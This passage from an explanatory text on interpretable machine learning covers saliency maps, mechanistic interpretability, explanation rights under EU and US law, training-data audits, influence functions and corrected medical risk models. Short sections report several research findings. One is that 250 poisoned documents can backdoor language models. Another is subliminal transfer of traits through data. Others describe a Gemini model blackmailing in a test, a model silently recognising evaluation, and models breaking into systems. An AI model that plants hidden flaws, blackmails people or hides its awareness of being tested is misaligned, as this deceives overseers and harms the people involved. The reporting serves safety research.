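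An explanation can also be accurate and still leave out nearly everything of interest. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's output. Rudin prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image mattered, but not how the network used them. Researchers often print the map only for the correct label, and a reader who sees a highlighted dog labeled "husky" may take this as a sign that the network can recognize a husky. Rudin points out that the maps could look just as convincing for a network that was always wrong.

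### What a partial explanation can do

The fidelity argument is weakest at its first step, because some explanations are not meant to reproduce the model. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In Rudin's example, a refused loan applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Anyone who can run the model can check this by entering the lower figure. If the model then approves the loan, the explanation is true of the model, even though nobody could use it to predict the next applicant's result.

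Rudin has a different objection to counterfactuals, which is that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest one for the person to make. One applicant can pay off $1,000 next week, while another would find it easier to change jobs. Counterfactuals also give little help to a judge or loan officer who knows something that is not in the database and wants to know how far to adjust the score. These are good reasons not to rely on counterfactuals alone, but they concern how useful an explanation is, while the fidelity argument concerned whether it is true.

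Some other methods are exact for certain kinds of model. If the black box is a large collection of decision trees, a version of SHAP can calculate the shares exactly, without sampling. Many neural networks are made up of many linear pieces, so a weighted sum can describe such a network exactly immediately around almost any input. But exact SHAP shares still depend on the comparison group, and a linear piece may be so small that any change an applicant could realistically make falls outside it.

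How much errors in an explanation matter depends on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for faults can tolerate a method that is often wrong, because each suspicious result only prompts a closer look. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with what the scan showed. Rudin says that either an interpretable model or an explanation of an opaque one would have revealed this. A prisoner refused parole, however, needs the reasons for one particular decision, and a method that is usually right could still get those reasons wrong.

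The remaining defence of post-hoc explanation is that some tasks may have no glass-box alternative. Rudin wrote in 2018 that, in years of work in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Much of that work used tables of meaningful features such as age and prior arrests. A five-item score card can't summarise a contract or answer a question in ordinary English, so people who use a large language model for these tasks have to accept it as it is or try to work out afterwards what it is doing.

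### Reverse-engineering neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain an opaque network by studying its parts, which in principle avoids Rudin's objection to explanations that only imitate the model. If they succeeded completely, they could describe what the network actually computes.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a plain-language guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how optimism in the field has risen and fallen. Researchers first looked for single neurons that represented single concepts, such as cats, and concluded that networks did not work that way. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, including one in a small network of 512 neurons that seemed to represent God. By 2024 and 2025, much of this work had proved unreliable. Different teams mapped the same model and got different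 results, and a combination labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

Two of the leading teams have since changed direction. Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where they could measure progress. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). That team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or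 within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is urgency. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes down, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing it down. Investigators also need to know why models have done things they should not have, such as breaking into real computer systems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

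Rudin's problem returns in a new form with one such tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first copy receives the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at some moment and describes it in words. The second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the words alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the words have to carry information about the internal state. But nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful, or even readable, so in principle it could produce wording that helps the second copy reconstruct the numbers but misleads a human reader.

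In practice the descriptions were useful. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Such checks are sensible when an explanation might be wrong, but they require a team of specialists with full access to the model, which a refused loan applicant does not have.

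In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons too soon. Cammarata helped produce some of the evidence that discouraged them, including a famous neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but now thinks they misread it. Many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs began with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%.

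The two figures come from different models and different tools, and in *I Can See Everything* Zvi Mowshowitz warns against treating the difference between them as a like-for-like improvement. Cammarata says that the 90% depends on what counts as "one job", and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Mowshowitz considers the work an important advance but thinks some readers have greatly oversold it.

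Even if Cammarata is right, a network of readable neurons would not yet be a glass box. It would be closer to what Lipton calls decomposable, but a person would still have to follow an enormous number of neurons to see how they produced one answer. For now, anyone who wants to know why a large neural network gave an answer gets a partial explanation that may not be accurate, and has to decide whether that is good enough for the purpose.

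### What the law accepts

Legislators and courts have already decided what is good enough for some decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person get a human involved, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether such information had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

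A dispute over a phone contract has since settled part of that question. An Austrian mobile operator turned away a customer, known as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford €10 a month. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score indicating very good credit. This explanation lacked detail and appeared to contradict the decision. Dun & Bradstreet argued that, because of trade secrecy, it did not have to say more.

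In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, her value on every factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the case, the Court suggests telling people how far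 different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes a full answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not simply exclude such cases from the right of access, as Austria's generally did.

The ruling allows a company to use a black box if it can explain truthfully and plainly how it used the person's data. But an explanation based on an imitation of the model may not describe what the company "actually applied", as the ruling requires. The linear model in the invented example above, for instance, would name race as a reason when the procedure never used it. A glass-box model does not guarantee compliance either. A bank could put the four-line CORELS list into a letter as it stands, but it would still have to write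 a summary of an additive model with 30 curves.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system seriously affects somebody. Many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits count as high-risk. The person affected can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation can provide this without being able to trace every calculation. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human had the final say. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, including the rules Article 86 relies on to determine which systems are high-risk, to as late as December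 2027 for these uses.

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must relate to factors the scoring system used, but the lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

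A lender could therefore use a black box and pick out the reasons with SHAP, provided that those reasons are features of the model. The commentary allows lenders to compare an applicant either with everyone who applied or with those who only just passed. SHAP users face a similar choice of comparison group, and in both cases the choice can change which reasons rank highest. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different reasons and both comply with the law.

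### Rudin's two proposed mandates

None of these laws requires an organisation to consider whether it could have used a glass-box model instead. Rudin proposes two possible mandates for certain high-stakes decisions. The stronger would ban organisations from deploying a black box if an interpretable model with the same level of performance existed, and selling one anyway might count as a form of false advertising. The weaker would allow black boxes but require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, so that customers could judge whether the extra complexity was worth it.

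The stronger mandate would threaten companies that charge for each prediction, since few customers would keep paying for a rule that fits on a card. Rudin considers this the one major obstacle that only policy can remove, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public. But Rudin accepts that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from useful work. BreezoMeter, for example, might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to publish it. The same example also supports a mandate, because BreezoMeter's secret model rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires while people were finding ash on their cars.

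Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should be hard to game, because people should have to become better borrowers to improve their credit scores. This is persuasive for credit but less so for fraud detection, where a feature can be an excellent sign of fraud only until fraudsters learn that the model uses it.

A regulator would also have trouble deciding when two models perform equally well. The half-point gap in accuracy between CORELS and COMPAS was small enough to treat as a tie. But if a black box had the same advantage in reading a million scans, it would get 5,000 more of them right, and a hospital might reasonably want it. The regulator would have to decide what counts as "interpretable" in each field, too.

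Rudin would make the organisation that wants to use the black box responsible for looking for an interpretable alternative. But building a good interpretable model takes expertise and computing time, and a company with a black box to sell has little reason to try very hard. If it fails, that doesn't show that a better team would have failed too. The weaker mandate has the same problem, because the company could make its own product look good by reporting the accuracy of a carelessly built score card. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to keep companies honest, but critics could show that the comparison was unfair only if they had the data to build a better score card.

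## Who can examine the training data, and what can they find?

Critics who want to build a better score card need the records used to build the original. The people those records describe may simply want to see and correct the data a system holds about them.

### Scrutable systems

Judy Kay's group at the University of Sydney called a system "scrutable" if its users could find out what it had recorded about them and why. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, gives the example of Jane, who reads an electronic newspaper that picks stories with the help of a user model, its record of her interests. If the newspaper shows her an item about a Flipper film, Jane should be able to find out that it has recorded her as a fan, based on her high ratings for similar films and her orders from an online service. Kay's group therefore stored the evidence for each entry in the model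 alongside the entry. Kay mainly wanted people to feel in control, but she also cites the 1995 European data protection directive, which entitled people to see their data in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source.

The Sydney researchers built a teaching website, Tutor, that adapted its pages to each student, but few students examined how it did so. *How to give the user a sense of control* reports that 29% of the 113 students in the first trial explored the adaptation, and only 27% of those, or about nine people, checked what it had added or left out. A later version, Tutor3, had a link on each adapted page that opened a copy with the added text in green and the omitted text in red. Of the five people who tried it, three needed help to find the link, and one could not work out how to reach the profile to change it. Most understood the coloured page once they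 got there, and the profile had only eight questions, but the paper still concludes that scrutability is "quite difficult to support".

Language models have since made it possible to write the profile in ordinary English. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposes that a program summarise a person's ratings and reviews in a short text that the person can edit. A second program then uses the text to rank films or hotels. Editing is worthwhile only if the second program responds to the changes. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, tested this on a recommender built around a language model. They changed a profile from a love of romantic comedies to a love of crime thrillers and had the recommender rate 330 films and programmes again, a third of which were crime titles. The predicted ratings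 rose slightly for everything. Crime titles went from 28% of the top 50 to 30%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then altered the network's internal state directly until a simple test of that state indicated a certain preference for crime. The crime titles still moved by an average of no more than 0.2 places out of 330. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to how the recommender was trained. It had learned to predict star ratings, and a profile helps with that mostly by showing how generously someone rates things in general. Jane could read every word of such a profile, correct it, and still get the same recommendations.

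### Readable data without a readable model, and the reverse

That recommender combines readable data with an opaque model. Auditors can inspect the weights of Allegheny County's screening tool, by contrast, but the child-welfare records it was trained on are confidential, for good reason.

A fault in public data can go unnoticed even when the model is readable. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a public American health survey had had a heart attack. One was an EBM, the additive model described earlier. With all 39 features, its AUC was 0.893. But one feature was a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and another was a chest scan. Doctors may make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack,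 so the two features partly revealed the answer. Without them, the EBM's AUC fell to 0.843, and the other nine models' AUCs fell by about as much.

Anyone could have read the EBM's curve for the chest scan. The curve shows how much a scan raises the prediction, but not whether the scan came before or after the heart attack. To suspect a problem, a reader has to know what the survey asked and consider the order of events. A glass-box model makes this easier by naming the feature and showing its weight, but readers still have to reason about it themselves, and a high AUC discourages them from doing so.

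### Datasheets and provenance audits

Documentation can supply some of the missing background. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where even cheap components come with a sheet describing their limits. The makers of a dataset would explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, and who will maintain it. A good datasheet for the health survey would state that "ever diagnosed" questions do not record the order of events.

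The people who make a dataset usually fill in its datasheet too, so outsiders need a way to check it. A provenance audit traces a dataset back to its sources and compares the material's original terms of release with the terms now attached to it. Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited more than 1,800 text datasets for fine-tuning language models. They found that listings on popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and that error rates exceeded 50%. Typically, the original terms got lost when somebody copied a dataset, merged it with others and uploaded the result. A developer who relied on the listing could break a licence without knowing it.

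Datasheets and audits don't require anyone to read the data. A developer can state in a datasheet that a corpus contains web pages from 2015 to 2024, and an auditor can confirm it, without either of them knowing what is on a particular page.

### Fully open corpora

Many developers publish the weights of their language models, but few publish the training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes both. In its announcement of the Olmo 3 models, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 calls a model "fully open" only if its training data, code and weights are all public, and names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as other examples. Olmo 3's main corpus, Dolma 3, contains 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and Ai2 (2025) released all of it. The technical report, also titled *Olmo 3* (2025), lists the contents of the training data in detail. For example, one set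 of computer-generated maths problems makes up 0.24% of the text in one stage of training.

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 added five smaller models. The release, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, includes the training data and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved partway through training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to see roughly when a model picked up an ability, then look at what it had been training on. They can also restart training from that point with different data.

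Other open corpora differ mainly in how they handle owners' rights. The Common Pile, which a group led by EleutherAI released in 2025, holds eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes a collection of 983,004 public-domain books from Harvard's library, with records of where each came from. The developers of Apertus, at two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, used web pages but excluded sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages that dated from before the opt-out.

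### Searching for matching text

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so people need a way to trace a model's answer to the relevant part of the training data. Ai2's OLMoTrace takes an answer from an Olmo model and highlights the phrases that appear word for word in that data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version covering the 3.2 billion documents used to train one Olmo 2 model.

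The program uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match for a phrase starting with "the Space Needle was built", it finds where that phrase would go in the list. The entry that shares the longest opening with the phrase must be next to that place, so the program checks only the entries immediately before and after. It repeats this for every starting point in the answer, many at a time.

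Most of the matches are uninformative, because phrases such as "one of the most" occur everywhere. OLMoTrace estimates how likely each phrase is by multiplying the relative frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the least likely phrases, about 23 for a 450-token answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation. In tests on 98 conversations, the search took 4.5 seconds on average.

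When Olmo said what event Seattle built the Space Needle for, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the source and judge whether to trust it. When Olmo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, one line of its calculation was also in the training data, so the model may have reproduced that line rather than worked it out.

Small changes easily defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match. For passages longer than 15 tokens, this left only short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. A close paraphrase or a translation would have the same effect.

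Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. If hundreds of pages in the training data give the history of the Space Needle, Olmo would probably have given the same answer about it without any one of them.

### Measuring influence

The direct way to find out whether a training example mattered is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining. Suppose a simple model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital by averaging past stays. It is trained on five patients who stayed 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 days, so it predicts 3 days for everybody. A new patient goes home the same day, which counts as a stay of 0 days. If the loss is half the squared error, the model's loss on this patient is 3² / 2, or 4.5.

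| Stay removed from the data | New prediction | New loss | Change in loss | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 | 6.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| 2 days (either patient) | 3.25 | 5.3 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 3 days | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 2 | 2 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

The record of the patient who stayed seven days contributed most to the error, though that patient is the least like the new one. A search for similar records would have returned the one-day patient, whose record improved the prediction. Even in a model this small, the records that contribute most to an error can be the least similar to the case being predicted.

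Retraining is practical for five patients but not for 3.2 billion documents. The last column of the table comes from a shortcut called an influence function, which statisticians developed decades ago and Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017. It estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here z is the training example to remove, z_test is the case whose prediction is in question, and n is the number of training examples. θ̂ stands for the trained model's parameters. The hospital model has only one, the average, which is 3. L is the loss, and its gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise with a slight increase in each parameter. The ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row so that the expression multiplies out to a single number.

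H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Removing one example hardly moves the lowest point of the loss if the loss curves sharply there, but can move it a long way if the curve is shallow. The formula uses H⁻¹ to convert the removed example's pull on the parameters into how far they would move.

In the hospital model, each gradient is the prediction minus the actual stay, which is 3 − 7 = −4 for the seven-day patient and 3 − 0 = 3 for the new one. H is 1 and n is 5, so the estimate is (1/5) × 3 × (−4) = −2.4, close to the true change of −2.5. The estimates would be closer still with thousands of patients, because no single patient could shift the average much.

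The influence-function formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. But developers usually stop training a large neural network before it settles, and its loss has many minima and long flat stretches where H has no usable inverse. H is also enormous, with 64 quintillion entries for a model with eight billion parameters. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they had to approximate H and search only a limited part of the training data. Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, judged the method unworkable for trillions of tokens.

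Influence-function estimates can also be wrong. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates often disagreed with the results of retraining, especially for deeper networks. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that in such networks the formula comes closer to approximating the effect of slightly adjusting the trained model than the effect of retraining it from scratch. Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that influence functions mostly do not work on large language models.

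Even a perfect leave-one-out result can mislead. If two pages make the same false claim, removing only one may change nothing, so each page would get an influence of zero even though the model learned the claim from them. Researchers who want a firm answer about a language model therefore tend to remove or change a whole group of examples and retrain. The start-up Guide Labs has instead tried to build tracing into its language model, Steerling-8B, from the beginning.

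### What outsiders found in open data

The Stanford Internet Observatory audited LAION-5B, an open dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web with their captions. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the observatory reported finding 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking its links against lists held by child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 links.

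LAION had tried to filter out illegal content before the first release. The filter failed, and outsiders discovered this because they could check the links themselves, which they could not have done with a company's private collection of images. But openness also let anybody download the list for at least 16 months before the withdrawal, and cleaning it did not change the models that developers had already trained.

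Researchers have linked a fault in Olmo 3's behaviour to particular training examples. After its main training, the model went through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. This improved Olmo 3 overall but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when a user presented them as fiction. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that researchers at Goodfire had traced part of the problem to pairs in which the response marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other declined. Goodfire could then change those examples and measure the effect.

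Goodfire's method also found changes that nobody had thought to look for. For example, preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and kill the fish by passing gas, a harmless change that no developer would have written a test for.

Keyword searches are little help with faults like these. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined a similar problem in Olmo 2, whose preference data contains 378,341 pairs. The researchers chose this problem partly because no particular word or format identified the responsible examples. They had to repeat all of preference training to check each proposed fix, so they studied one behaviour thoroughly instead of several. A well-funded laboratory can afford that, but repeating the main stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens, would cost much more.

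Some researchers have studied the model's abilities instead of its faults. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports their finding that writing with a lot of dialogue had an outsized influence on the model's social reasoning. Ai2 also lists gaps in medical knowledge among the problems that outsiders have found. These accounts come from Ai2, which releases the data and wants others to value it, but anyone who doubts them can examine the data.

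### Faults that reading cannot reveal

At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 34,000 years to read Dolma 3 without a break, so auditors have to rely on samples and software. Some serious faults come from very few documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly rose with the size of the model or its training data. If 250 such documents were among the 3.2 billion in Olmo 2's training data, an auditor who read 100,000 at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing one.

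Training data can give a model a trait even when there seems to be nothing in the data for an auditor to find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. When the researchers used a teacher they had trained to behave badly generally, the student also learned to behave badly, even after they had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

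The effect occurs with ordinary sentences as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model that favored dolphins paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for accuracy. Student models trained on these named the dolphin 19 percentage points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The gap was 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was weaker for some other animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

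It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect was a quirk of one training method, LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less computation by freezing its weights and training a small add-on. A setting called the rank limits how complex the add-on can be. They found that the effect peaked at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. In one experiment, a student model was trained with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, and in 1% when the instruction called it Qwen.

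Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this five months later. The size of each training step needs adjusting for each rank. When they adjusted it, the peak disappeared and the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the simplest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. But students whose weights could all change also acquired the preference when they had far more data. Other techniques that developers use to limit how much a model changes also strengthened the effect.

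So subliminal learning is not just an artifact of LoRA, though it remains sensitive to details and works best when teacher and student start as the same model. Many developers now train models on text that other models wrote, so the conditions for it are not unusual. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports what may be a related case at Google DeepMind. A version of Gemini would resort to blackmail in a contrived test, and removing suspect examples from its fine-tuning data often failed to stop such behaviour. For certain small sets of prompts, removing the prompts made no difference, but having a different model write the responses did. The researchers still don't know which features of the text carried the behaviour.

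If that is right, an auditor may learn more from knowing which model wrote a passage than from reading it. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. Auditors can therefore use provenance records to spot a risk that is invisible in the text.

### Privacy, copyright and trade secrets

Some training data should stay closed. A hospital can't publish patient records so that strangers can check a risk score, but it can let approved auditors examine the records under supervision.

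Publishing only the model can still expose private training data, and a readable model can be a particular problem. For example, a printed decision tree may show how many training cases ended at each leaf. If one leaf reads "woman, over 90, from the village clinic: 1 case, positive", her neighbours may be able to work out her test result. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (Ferry et al., 2023) shows how to rebuild part of the training data from a published tree or rule list, with probabilities in place of the missing values. It also reports that provably optimal models often leaked less than greedily built ones of the same accuracy because they were more compact. This gives methods like CORELS a privacy advantage that is separate from their readability.

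Copyright gives developers a strong reason not to publish their training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that more than a hundred infringement lawsuits over generative AI are pending. A company that publishes its corpus lets any author search it for evidence. Keeping the corpus secret does not fully protect the company, however, because a model's output can reveal what it was trained on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection that developers have often used for training. The amount memorised varied enormously, but in extreme cases the researchers could get a model to produce a whole book almost word for word.

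Courts have not settled whether a model that can do this contains a copy of the book in the legal sense. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to say that it does only if the text is easy to extract, an outcome they consider unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, but had no such clients as of July 2026.) Openly licensed collections such as the Common Pile avoid much of the problem, but they leave out most of the books and journalism published in recent years.

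Companies also treat the choice and mixture of data as a trade secret. That reason is plausible, since rivals could save a great deal of money by copying a good mixture. But secrecy also hides any data a company would be embarrassed to have used, and outsiders can't tell which reason a company has for it.

### What developers must disclose

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The duty began in August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. Providers fill in a European Commission template with the names of large public datasets, the kinds of licensed, user and computer-generated data, and the websites that supplied the most scraped text, which for most companies means the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A newspaper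 could learn from the list that a company had scraped its site, but not which articles it took, and a small blog might not be listed at all.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has also required developers of generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022 to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025, arguing that it took trade secrets without compensation and forced companies to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

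Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, deals more with the quality of training data than with its disclosure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must document where the data came from and how they prepared it, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. They do not have to show the public any of this, but regulators can demand the datasets where they need them to do their job. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including Article 10.

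Someone refused a loan depends on a regulator to examine the bank's training data. For general-purpose models, the public gets a summary of the data, which helps people decide what to ask but rarely lets them check the answers. Stanford researchers had to test individual links in LAION-5B. They already knew that the images came from the open web, which is what a summary could have shown.

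## How can faults in the data or the model be corrected?

Once people have found a fault, they can change the data and retrain the model, or change the trained model directly. The choice is hardest when the data are accurate but the model trained on them still makes dangerous predictions, as happened in a study of pneumonia.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

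The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, even though doctors consider asthma a serious danger for these patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017), who worked on the networks, recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients probably sought help sooner because they paid more attention to their breathing, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. Together these made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A hospital relying on a model that treated them as low-risk might have sent them home.

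The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, but they set the networks aside because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

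Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died, and describes each with 46 features. They trained the kind of additive model that Microsoft later released as the explainable boosting machine, and compared it with other methods on 4,352 patients whom they had left out of training:

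| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pair terms | 0.858 |

The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model.

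The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, and its curves showed others like it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got earlier and more intensive care. The rule-learning program had not revealed these other patterns in the 1990s, but the networks had probably learned them, so the researchers' worry about hidden faults was reasonable.

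The risk curve was oddly flat for heart rates between 40 and 120, which revealed a quirk in the data. No patient had a recorded heart rate in that range, because the people who compiled the data had entered normal rates as zero.

### Why checking the records is not enough

Suppose 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if treated at home, but only 5% die in intensive care. If hospitals send all of them to intensive care, the records contain only the 5% death rate. An auditor could compare every record with the patient's chart and find no mistakes. Collecting more records would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

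A standard accuracy test would not reveal the problem either. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that rates asthma patients as low-risk does better on the test than one that does not. Comparing death rates for patients with and without asthma would show the pattern, but someone would have to think to compare them and know enough medicine to distrust the result. The most direct way to measure the risk asthma patients face without hospital care would be to send some of them home at random, which would be unethical.

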